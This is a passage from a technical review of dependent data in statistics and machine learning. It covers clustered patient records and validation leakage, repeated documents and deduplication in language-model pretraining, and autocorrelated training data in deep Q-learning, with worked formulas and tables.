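In the table, comparing patient averages gives a larger standard error than the cluster-robust method, whose standard error is too low. Each patient makes up a quarter of a group and pulls the group average towards their own values, which makes the residuals too small. A cluster bootstrap that draws four patients from each group gives the same low figure of 1.58. The cluster-robust estimate is also imprecise because it depends on eight patients, however many measurements each one supplies.

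Several corrections help:

- Dividing each patient's residuals by √(1 − 1/4) raises the cluster-robust standard error to 1.83, which matches the comparison of averages.
- A t distribution with six degrees of freedom replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.45.
- The wild cluster bootstrap, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller recommended in 2008 for data with few clusters, keeps every patient in the sample. It randomly flips the signs of all of a patient's residuals together and refits the model. With eight patients, there are only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs.
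- A permutation test reassigns the diagnoses to whole patients. Eight patients allow 70 divisions into two groups of four, and 32 of them give a difference of at least 2 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.46. With three patients in each group, the p-value could never fall below 0.1.

Cross-validation also becomes unreliable with few patients. Aggul's test groups contained about 15 children each, and the random forest's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across them. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Gaël Varoquaux advises against holding out one patient at a time and recommends many random splits, each with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set. Using many splits makes the estimate depend less on any one of them, but it adds no patients. If the data come from three hospitals,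 no resampling method can establish how a model will do at a fourth, so researchers need to collect data from more hospitals.

### How much one patient's predicted risk varies

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. An error bar on each parameter doesn't directly show how reliable that risk is. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, therefore recommend a bootstrap check on the predictions:

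1. Fit the model and record its predicted risk for every patient.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size and repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of inputs and any tuning. (If patients have several records, draw whole patients.)
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
4. Repeat at least 200 times. Plot each patient's new predictions against the original one.

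A narrow band around the diagonal of this instability plot means the refitted models give similar predictions. Riley and Collins applied the check to data on 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days, and to smaller random samples of these patients. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) added a sample of 500.

| Patients used for fitting | Method | Original predicted risk | Approximate range after refitting |
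|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Logistic regression | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 500 | Lasso | 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 752 | Lasso | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 752 | Random forest, default settings | 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 40,830 | Lasso | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The rows for 500 and 40,830 patients allow the most direct comparison, because the method and the original risk are the same. The AUC did not reflect the difference between them. It was 0.82 with 500 patients and 0.80 with all of them, and refitting the 500-patient model mostly gave values between 0.77 and 0.82. The AUC summarises how well a model ranks all the patients, so it can stay steady while individual risks change a great deal.

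A model's settings also affect how much its predictions change. Limiting the random forest's trees to three levels reduced the average change in predicted risk from 0.047 to 0.019, which equals the lasso's average change.

Even small changes in estimated risk matter near a treatment threshold. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted model estimates his risk at 0.051, but the average estimate over bootstrap models is 0.047.

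The check measures only how much predictions vary between samples. If every refitted model picks up the same bias from the data, the plot can show little variation and fail to reveal the bias.

### Models that will see the same patients again

Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, argues that a record-wise split can be correct. If the records are independent draws from a mixture in which each patient has a different distribution, a record-wise split gives the training and test sets the same distribution. A patient-wise split does not, because the held-out patient's records may be unlike anyone else's, so a low score may mean that the training set lacked part of the pattern. In voice data that Little examined, successive records from the same patient were almost uncorrelated.

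But successive records from one patient can have low correlation and still not be independent evidence about new patients. In the blood-marker example, each patient's ten measurements could scatter randomly around that patient's average, but they would all share that average. Little's model therefore justifies a record-wise split if future records come from the same patients. For new patients, the shared average is the main source of uncertainty.

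Missing patterns also cannot fully explain the gap between the two splits, because Chaibub Neto and colleagues got high record-wise scores even with shuffled diagnoses. However, patient-wise scores can underestimate a model's performance in a small study, as Little argues. In data that Saeb and colleagues used to recognise activities such as walking and sitting, the patient-wise error fell from 27% with two people to about 7% with 30, while the record-wise error stayed at about 2%.

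If a model will be used on the same patients it was trained on, predicting a permanent diagnosis already in the training data is unnecessary, but earlier records can help predict outcomes that change, such as mood or seizures. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage*, including another recording of the same person in the training set reduced the error from 0.218 to 0.156 among 54 participants. Lønfeldt, Olesen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting obsessive-compulsive disorder episodes in adolescents using a wearable biosensor*, also got better results on later data from the same patients than on new patients, though they had only nine participants.

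Even then, a random split lets the model train on records from a patient's future, as Saeb and colleagues point out in their reply to Little. A fairer test holds out the later records. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, for example, describes training on the first 70% of each participant's assessments and testing on the rest. The difference can be small. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of brain measurements made with infrared light, holding out consecutive blocks of each person's trials instead of random trials lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

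The model should also predict better than a guess based on the patient's own history. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that always guessing a person's own average mood explained over 80% of the variance in some measures. About 77% of the studies they reviewed made no such comparison. They propose reporting each patient's "user lift", the reduction in error compared with that guess.

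## Repeated documents in language-model training data

A document that appears many times in a language model's training data forms a cluster, much as one patient's records do. Exact copies form the tightest clusters, while paraphrases and translations form looser ones because they word nearly the same content differently. Developers remove most copies before training, but they miss some, and they also repeat good text on purpose when they run short of it. The harm depends heavily on how evenly the repetition is spread across the corpus. Training on a whole corpus a few times does little harm, but in one experiment, repeating a small pool of documents until it made up a tenth of the training tokens did as much damage as removing a third of the compute.

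### A small pool repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, gave the first controlled evidence on the effects of repeated data. In their main runs, 90% of the training tokens came from text that the model saw once and 10% from a repeated subset. Repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny one very many times did little harm, but repeating a subset of intermediate size did severe damage. When they repeated 0.1% of the data about 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than a normally trained model with 340 million.

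Repeated data harmed the models' ability to copy text the most. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, the loss on ordinary text rose as if the model had shrunk by a factor of at most 1.15. On a copying test made of one paragraph repeated 11 times, the loss rose as if the model had shrunk by a factor of up to three.

Every model in that study trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smaller models had far more text per parameter than the larger ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. The standard budget was the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and further runs of the smaller models used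 between a quarter and four times that amount.

The repeated pool always supplied 10% of the tokens. For T training tokens, R repeats and a pool of D unique tokens,

R × D = 0.1 × T

so more repeats mean a smaller pool. The researchers scattered the copies at random through the training data and tested every model on about 150 million tokens that they had kept out of it. They measured the damage as a compute-equivalent loss. If a run without repetition could reach the same test loss with 67% of the compute, the compute-equivalent loss is 33%.

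| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 million | 344 million |
| Training tokens | 680 million | 6.9 billion |
| Worst repeat count | About 1,400 | About 155 |
| Unique tokens in the pool at that count | About 50,000 | About 4.5 million |
| Compute-equivalent loss | 19% | 33% |

The four sizes in between lost 19%, 21%, 21% and 26%. If the repeated tokens had been useless but harmless, each run would have wasted only about 10% of its compute, so the copies also made the model worse at predicting other text.

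To convert losses into compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the six standard runs without repetition:

loss = 2.365 + 664,700 / C^0.317

where C is the number of training operations. Six points are barely enough to fit a curve with three parameters. The researchers therefore treat the percentages as point estimates and only the peak at an intermediate repeat count as a robust finding. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure the variation between seeds.

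This caution matters most for the apparent growth of the damage with model size. By the fitted curve, a compute-equivalent loss of 19% raises the smallest model's test loss by about 3.5%, and one of 33% raises the largest model's by about 2.6%. The larger model wastes more compute only because its curve is flatter, so that even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. How flat it is depends on the estimated floor of 2.365. (Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the smaller models lie closer to the floor and are less certain for that reason, but their curve puts the smallest model 2.4 above it and the largest only 0.6.)

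The most damaging number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, as N^−0.96, and hardly changed with the length of training. Extended to 30 billion parameters, nearly 90 times the largest size tested, the trend would make two repeats the most damaging. The trend cannot hold at every size, because it eventually gives less than one repeat. According to the abstract, the most damaging pool grows faster than compute, but in the fitted law it grows slightly slower, as C^0.93.

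### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Training minimises the average loss, and memorised text has a loss near zero, so a model can lower its average loss by memorising repeated text even if it gets worse at predicting new text. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with rough numbers. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with half as many has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training data but predicts the rest only as well as the smaller model, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, which is lower than 2.0.

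Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a linear regression, so it does not require a neural network. The outcome depends exactly on many inputs, but the model sees only m of them. The unseen inputs act as noise. The training set has n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each, and all copies of an example carry the same noise. If the unseen part has variance s², the expected test error is

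s² × [1 + trace(B⁻¹ (C₁ + r²C₂) B⁻¹)], with B = C₁ + rC₂

Here C₁ is XᵀX for the single examples and C₂ is XᵀX for one copy of each repeated example. The damage comes from r², because the variance of the noise grows in proportion to r² for r copies of an example, but only in proportion to r for r separate examples, whose noise partly cancels.

In a model with one parameter, such as an average, the harm from repeated data always grows with the number of copies, r. For example, if 900 values appear once and one value appears 100 times, the effective sample size of their average is 1,000²/(900 + 100²) = 92. Deleting all 100 copies would raise it to 900 and give a much better estimate.

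A model with many parameters can confine the harm. An example with m inputs of variance 1 has a squared length of about m. Along the direction in which that example lies, its r copies have a weight of rm, against a weight of n for the single examples. The model therefore fits a share rm/(n + rm) of the copied noise, and this distorts its predictions for every new example that points partly the same way. If the repeated examples are few compared with m, they lie in nearly separate directions, and together they add about

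(d/m) × [rm/(n + rm)]²

to the test error, in units of s². The next table applies the theory to 9,000 single examples, 1,000 rows of repeats and 100 parameters.

| Repeats (r) | Repeated examples (d) | Share of the copied noise that the model fits | Test error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 53% | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 92% | 0.019 |

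With 10 repeats, the copies have too little influence on the model to do much harm. With 1,000, the model memorises a single example almost completely, but this makes the model less accurate in only one of its 100 directions. With 100 repeats, it fits more than half of the noise in ten directions. Its squared error on the copied examples falls by 78%, while its excess error on new examples is nearly four times as large as without repetition.

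In this approximation, the damage is greatest when r = n/m, here 90. More parameters therefore move the peak towards fewer repeats of a larger pool, as in the language models. But the regression explains why there is a peak better than where it lies, because its peak also moves with the amount of unique data, and the language models showed little sign of that.

### The effective sample size of gradients

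When copies differ in wording, we need to measure how similarly the model treats them. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of the loss on each document. Suppose a corpus expresses K equally common meanings and training draws n documents at random. Suppose also that each gradient has variance σ² around the overall average, and that two documents' gradients have correlation ρ if the documents share a meaning and are uncorrelated otherwise.

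As with clustered records, the variance of the sum is nσ² plus a covariance for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs. Here a pair shares a meaning with probability 1/K, so its average covariance is ρσ²/K. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average gradient:

(σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(n−1)/K]

The bracket is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(n−1)/K)

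This is the cluster formula with the number of other members in a document's cluster replaced by (n−1)/K, the average number of other documents with the same meaning.

If a million documents express 100,000 meanings, each document has about ten others that share its meaning. If ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2 and the effective sample size is 500,000. If ρ = 0.5, the factor is 6 and the effective sample size is about 167,000. Adding another million documents would raise that only to about 182,000, because the effective sample size can never exceed K/ρ, which is 200,000 here. The same corpus has a smaller effective sample size for a model with a higher ρ.

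If some meanings are more common than others, K becomes 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the documents. If one template makes up 1% of the corpus in the example, K drops from 100,000 to about 9,100, and with ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size drops from 167,000 to 18,000. Deleting the template would restore nearly all of the effective sample size. The figure of 18,000 is probably too low, because the formula describes an average over all parameters and the regression shows that a large model can confine such damage to a few directions.

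### Translations and near neighbours

To test whether ρ grows with ability, Kazdan and colleagues made altered versions of 1,000 web texts by translating them into Chinese, French and German, dropping or garbling some of the words, or capitalising every other letter. They then compared the gradient of each altered text with that of the original. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, so language and capitalisation affected the gradient more than meaning did. In stronger models, a text and its translation had clearly more similar gradients than unrelated texts did. The similarity also increased during training, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given level.

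The number of near neighbours also grows with the corpus. The same researchers used a separate model to convert about 190 million documents from a deduplicated collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, they measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. The similarity followed a smooth power law up to about a million documents but rose much faster beyond ten million. In a collection of 44 million model-written documents, the similarity departed from the power law at a sample size about a tenth as large.

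Some of this acceleration follows from arithmetic. If a document has one near-duplicate in a corpus of 190 million documents, a random sample of one million has a 0.5% chance of including that near-duplicate, while a sample of 100 million has a 53% chance. A small sample can therefore look almost free of duplicates even if the full corpus is not.

Neither result proves that paraphrases harm large models as much as copies do. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so their training experiments used exact copies, which they consider a worst case.

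### Several passes over the whole corpus

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to about four passes over a corpus was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. This is compatible with the damage from repeating a small pool of documents, because a full pass repeats every document equally. Similarly, a least-squares fit stays the same if every example is copied equally but shifts if only a few are. A language model even gains from a second pass, because it does not learn everything it could from the text in the first.

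*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tested the effect of uneven repetition while holding the total and unique token counts fixed. In one set of runs, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw twice. In the other, a third came from a smaller subset that it saw four times. The smaller subset gave a higher loss in all 18 matched comparisons, by 0.004 bits per byte on average. This matches the direction of the cluster formula for unequal sizes, whose factor rises from 1.5 to 2 if the copies are perfectly correlated. The order of the repeats had a much larger effect. Replaying each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

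Scaling laws for repeated data disagree about what happens after many passes. Muennighoff and colleagues replace the token count in the Chinchilla law with an effective count for R passes over U unique tokens:

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

If the fitted constant R* were 15, four passes would count as 3.7 and a hundred as 16. Under this rule, further passes can become worthless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token in full and add a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

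P × (R−1) × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The loss can then rise with further passes, and it rises sooner in larger models.

The evidence favours a penalty for repetition. Chai and Xiong had 80 runs on repeated text with a matching single pass over the same text, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the effective count cannot reproduce. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law predicted to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The effective count gave a model with 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The full version of their own law gave one with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, which reached a lower perplexity of 17.7.

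Chai and Xiong measured the penalty directly, by comparing repeated runs with equally long runs on fresh text:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R−1) × N/U

Training for four passes with a total of 20 tokens per parameter uses five unique tokens per parameter, so z = 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.012. For the most damaging pool in the 344-million-parameter model, z is 154 × 344/4.44, or about 12,000. The formula does not hold for z that large, and in milder tests it overstated the extra loss from repeating part of a corpus by a factor of about four. Even so, the two kinds of repetition clearly fall in different ranges of z.

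The ratio also explains why studies disagree about model size. When every model had one billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four on web text. When models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with half of those tokens from a subset repeated eight times, the extra loss on web text was a third smaller at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million. On code, it was a fifth smaller.

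The harm from repeated documents depends on how developers train the model. Lovelace and colleagues reduced it by about 70% by raising weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to ten times its usual strength. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their figures may be too high for models trained with it.

### Deduplication at several thresholds

Because of masking, removing one document at a time would not reveal a repeated pool. Deduplication removes all but one copy, but its result depends on what counts as a copy. The usual method, MinHash, estimates the similarity s of two documents as the number of short word sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. It gives each document a list of random fingerprints, each of which matches between two documents with probability s. It then divides the fingerprints into b groups of k and flags the pair if every fingerprint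 in at least one group matches, which has probability

1 − (1 − s^k)^b

*FineWeb2* (2025), on a multilingual web collection, used 14 groups of 8. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), on a model for manufacturing texts, used 20 groups of 20.

| Similarity of the two documents | Chance of detection, 14 groups of 8 | Chance of detection, 20 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 21% |
| 0.9 | Over 99% | 93% |

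Two corpora deduplicated with MinHash can contain very different numbers of near-copies, depending on the settings used. No setting reliably finds paraphrases and translations, because they share few word sequences with the original. ManufactuBERT adds a step to remove documents that mean the same thing. It represents each document's meaning as a list of numbers and removes documents whose lists are too close to another document's.

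A developer can train the same model on versions of the corpus deduplicated at different thresholds. If stricter removal keeps lowering the test loss, the copies left by looser thresholds were still doing harm. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes such a comparison, ranging from no further deduplication to removing repeated passages inside documents. A stricter threshold leaves less text and can force extra passes over it, so each version needs enough text for the planned run.

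The FineWeb2 team trained models on 350 billion tokens before and after deduplication in several languages. Deduplication generally helped, but in some languages it made little or no difference. Those languages still benefited when the team chose which documents to repeat based on how many copies it had found, so the number of copies is some indication of a document's quality.

The test text needs the same care, because copies of training documents in it inflate the score, just as a random split of medical records does when it puts the same patient in both the training and test sets. The gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text can also be misleading. When Chai and Xiong replayed text several times in a row, that gap nearly vanished while the loss on new text rose.

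### Why a ladder of small models can miss the fault

Developers usually test a corpus by training small models of several sizes and extrapolating to the large one. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents. Even with small pools, the smaller models stayed close to the normal scaling curve, but the larger ones fell increasingly behind it, so a forecast based on the smaller models would have been too optimistic.

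One reason is that the number of repeats changes along the ladder of model sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 34 million parameters makes about 7 passes over a pool of 100 million tokens, while one with 344 million makes about 69. The same number of repeats can also affect the two models differently. For example, 155 repeats is close to the worst case for the larger model but far from it for the smaller one. Hernandez and colleagues saw this at about 122 repeats, where models followed the normal trend up to 100 million parameters and then departed from it sharply.

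*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes failed forecasts about the best mixture of sources to small trials that repeat data less than the full run does. Suppose a run of a trillion tokens will take 5% of them from a source with 10 billion unique tokens. The run will go through that source five times, but a trial of 10 billion tokens would need only 500 million from it and would repeat nothing. Cutting the source to 100 million unique tokens for the trial restores the five passes. If the trial model is smaller by the same factor as its data, the number of unique tokens per parameter also matches.

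Matching the repeats does not make a small model recognise translations. For that, Kazdan and colleagues propose estimating K from the corpus itself. If a share q of the documents in a random sample of size S have a relative in the sample, then

K ≈ (S−1) / (−log(1−q))

so 1% of a sample of 100,000 implies about 10 million distinct meanings. In their ladders, a corrected scaling law predicted the losses with an average error of 0.9% using the estimated K and 0.8% using the true one. The repeats there were exact, however. For paraphrases, the developer must first decide how similar two documents have to be to count as relatives, and the answer depends on the model that will train on them.

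## Consecutive frames and other time-ordered training data

In a video, a sensor log or a price series, each example resembles its neighbours in time. This autocorrelation can disrupt training that takes the examples in order, and it also means that they carry less information than the same number of independent examples. Shuffling can prevent the disruption but adds no information. The best-known case is the deep Q-network (DQN), a game-playing network that learned poorly from successive frames until its designers shuffled them. Later networks learned from unshuffled frames, so autocorrelation alone does not explain DQN's poor learning.

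### Why the order of the frames matters

DQN, which DeepMind developed, learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. For a state s (the last four frames) and an action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The action brings a reward r and a new state s′, and training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

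where γ is a discount slightly below 1. The record (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition. The network chooses about 15 actions a second, so successive transitions are nearly identical and push the parameters in nearly the same direction.

The effect appears even in a model with one parameter, w, trained on 50 examples of +1 and 50 of −1, where each step moves w a tenth of the way to the current example. In random order, w typically stays within about 0.25 of 0, the best value. If all the +1s come first, w climbs to 0.99, then falls to −0.99 as the −1s erase the effect of the earlier examples. Its mean squared error on the whole dataset is then 1.98, against about 1.05 in random order. The average loss has the same minimum in both cases, but training on the sorted data ends much farther from it.

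A neural network can distinguish situations by their inputs, but it uses many of the same weights for all of them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) explains that training on correlated experiences in order can make the network overfit recent data and forget older data. DQN also has a feedback loop, because its parameters determine which examples come next. If it starts to favour moving left, most of the new frames will show the left side of the screen.

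### Experience replay

Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin introduced in 1992, breaks up the time order of the training data. DQN keeps its last million transitions in a buffer. After every fourth action, it draws 32 of them at random and takes one training step on their average gradient. Only about one batch in ten contains two transitions less than 100 steps apart, so the gradients in a batch partly cancel. Training also keeps reusing old situations while they remain in the buffer.

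In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues tested DQN with and without replay, and with and without a target network. The target network is an occasionally updated copy of the parameters that calculates the targets, so that these don't shift at every step. The table gives the best average scores after training on 10 million frames.

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
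|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

With the target network in place, removing replay cut the scores by a factor of 2.6 to 31. But replay changes the order of transitions and also uses each one about eight times on average at DQN's usual settings, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from autocorrelation. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) gives this reuse of hard-to-collect experience, along with stability, as one reason the field adopted replay.

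### Stable training without a buffer

An agent can learn without replay by playing many games at once. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a version of Q-learning with neither a buffer nor a target network. It normalises the signals inside the network and trains on parallel copies of the game. PQN was competitive with Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, and up to 50 times faster than DQN. Parallel games also reduce autocorrelation, because each batch mixes frames from unrelated moments. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 400 parallel environments for this purpose. PQN's success therefore shows that a replay buffer is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that autocorrelated training data is harmless.

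Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), training DQN on 58 Atari games with a replay buffer that held only one transition. Its median performance stayed close to random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each game. Small and moderate buffers also gave poor results. Their method, Stream-Q, learns from each transition once, in order, and then discards it. With one setting for all 58 games, it did far better than the other methods without a buffer.

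Stream-Q leaves the autocorrelation in place. Each update even includes a fading sum of recent gradients, which makes successive updates more alike. The main changes control the scale of the updates. Stream-Q standardises the inputs and rewards, normalises the signals inside the network, and starts with few connections between units. Its optimiser also limits every step. If u is the proposed change to a parameter, the optimiser computes

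v = max(β × previous v, |u|)

and changes the parameter by α·u/v, where α is the step size and β is slightly below 1. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no single update can move a parameter by more than α. In the earlier example of an extreme gradient, Adam moved the parameter by a total of about 30 times the learning rate.

The success depends on several components, whose importance varies by game. On Frostbite, removing any one of input normalisation, layer normalisation, reward scaling or the sum of recent gradients severely reduced performance. On Enduro, only removing the optimiser made much difference. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this work by choosing step sizes according to how much they change the network's output.

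As with loss spikes, the data seem to cause failure mainly when the training method is already fragile. These experiments show that a network can learn well despite autocorrelation, but they do not measure how much harm autocorrelation does by itself, because none of them changed only the order of the frames.

### Mixing and the blocking argument

Even if training is stable, autocorrelated examples carry less information than independent ones. To say how much less for a general model, theorists measure how quickly the past stops helping to predict the future. The β-mixing coefficient at lag k is

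β(k) = average over pasts of [largest value of |P(A | past) − P(A)|]

where A can be any event at least k steps ahead. It is 0 if the future is independent of the past.

Suppose a machine is on half the time and keeps its current state at each step with probability 0.9. If it is on now, the probability that it will be on k steps later is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^k, so β(k) = 0.5 × 0.8^k. This is 0.4 after one step, 0.05 after ten and 0.006 after twenty. The series is exponentially mixing because its coefficients fall at least as fast as some exponential curve.

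The blocking argument uses this decay to turn one long series into nearly independent examples. Gahtan and Bronstein set it out for networks that predict the next value of a series:

1. Divide the m examples into B blocks of length d + 1 and keep the first example of each block, called an anchor.
2. Compare the anchors with B truly independent examples from the same distribution. The probability of any event differs between the two by at most (B − 1) × β(d + 1).
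3. Choose d large enough that β(d + 1) is at most 1/m. Under exponential mixing, d only has to grow in proportion to log m, so B is of order m/log m.
4. Apply a standard theorem for i.i.d. data to the B anchors, and add the difference from step 2 to its probability of failure.

The discarded examples are not a problem because starting the blocks one step later gives another set of anchors. The d + 1 possible sets together cover all the data, and each has the same expected error bound.

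Gahtan and Bronstein give an example with ρ = 0.8, about 18,000 examples, and the previous 32 values as inputs. The inputs of nearby examples overlap, so d has to be about 77, which leaves about 230 anchors. The autoregressive formula gives an effective sample size of 2,000. Blocking gives a much lower number because the anchors must be nearly independent for every possible event, while the formula concerns only the variance of a mean. The count of 230 is therefore enough for a guarantee but does not estimate how much information the data contain.

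### A slower guarantee for deep Q-learning

Earlier theory for DQN treated the replayed transitions as independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, dropped this assumption. They used τ-mixing, a weaker condition than β-mixing that compares only the averages of smooth functions instead of the probabilities of all events. Let s be the smoothness of the function that the network has to learn and d its effective number of inputs. Ignoring logarithms, the error bounds for n examples are

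independent data: n^(−s/(2s+d))

dependent data: n^(−s/(2s+2d))

With s = 2 and d = 4, the exponents are −1/4 and −1/6. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many independent examples but 64 times as many dependent ones.

The doubling of d in Halgryn and colleagues' rate comes from a term for the complexity of the network, which is squared in their bound but not in the bound for independent data. They attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but the effective sample size in their proof is of order n/log n, which would slow the rate by only a logarithmic factor. The slower rate may therefore reflect the proof technique, and they do not show that every method must be this slow.

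In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) proved a more favourable result for exponentially β-mixing data, where a neural network trained by gradient descent can achieve essentially the same rate as with independent data. Their result covers ordinary regression, not Q-learning, and needs the stronger mixing condition.

Halgryn and colleagues also measured dependence in three simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, dependence between states faded slowly. It faded much faster within batches drawn from the buffer, but did not vanish. They drew these batches in contiguous blocks because DQN's usual random draws can repeat or reorder transitions, which their theory does not allow. The theory also assumes a fixed way of playing, but DQN's play changes as it learns.

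### Learning curves under autocorrelation

Dependence in training data may delay learning without much changing its rate. In *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, Bi and Calhoun (2025) fitted a kernel regression, a flexible method for smooth curves, to artificial first-order autoregressive data with ρ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At a given sample size n, the error was higher for larger ρ, but the three learning curves had similar slopes on logarithmic axes. When they plotted the error against the effective sample size, n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ), the curves coincided.

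By this formula, one independent example is equivalent to 1.5 examples at ρ = 0.2, 3 at ρ = 0.5 and 9 at ρ = 0.8. If the error falls as n^(−2/3), the error at ρ = 0.8 is (9/1.5)^(2/3) = 3.3 times as high as at ρ = 0.2 for the same n. Using six times as much data at ρ = 0.8 removes the difference, whatever the value of n. Under the bound for deep Q-learning, the disadvantage would instead keep growing with n.

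The curves may differ in other tasks. Gahtan and Bronstein compared series with the same effective sample size and found cases in which stronger dependence gave a smaller gap between training and test error. The gap also shrank much faster than their bound predicts. A likely reason is that matching the effective sample size makes the series with ρ = 0.8 six times as long as the one with ρ = 0.2. If the noise in each new value is fresh, as in the setting of Ziemann and Tu, the extra examples add information about how to predict the next value. Bi and Calhoun's theory also excludes some data with very long-range dependence, for which the effective sample size may grow more slowly than n.

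### The block bootstrap

Suppose a weather model's daily errors have a standard deviation of 3 °C and follow a first-order autoregressive process with ρ = 0.8. Over 900 days, the average error is 0.25 °C. The naive standard error, which treats the daily errors as independent, is 3/√900 = 0.10 °C. This puts the average 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the model appears significantly biased. The correct standard error is three times as large, 0.30 °C, so the average is less than one standard error from zero.

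An ordinary bootstrap of single days repeats the mistake. The block bootstrap, which Hans Künsch developed for such data in 1989, keeps the autocorrelation within short stretches:

1. Divide the series into blocks of ℓ consecutive days, or list every possible block of that length, including overlapping ones.
2. Draw blocks with replacement until the new series has about the original length.
3. Refit the model to many such series and measure the spread, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

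If the model uses earlier values as inputs, the analyst should first build complete rows of inputs and outcomes and then draw blocks of rows. Otherwise the joins between blocks would create sequences that never happened.

For an average, the typical result can be calculated exactly. The table gives it for the 900 days, using blocks that do not overlap.

| Block length (days) | Number of blocks | Typical bootstrap standard error |
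|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 180 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.28 |

In a block bootstrap, short blocks make the standard error too small because they cut the dependence at every join. Long blocks leave few to draw from, so the estimated standard error varies more from one 900-day series to another, by about 25% with nine blocks compared with about 13% with 30. A block length of about 25 days best balances the two problems here.

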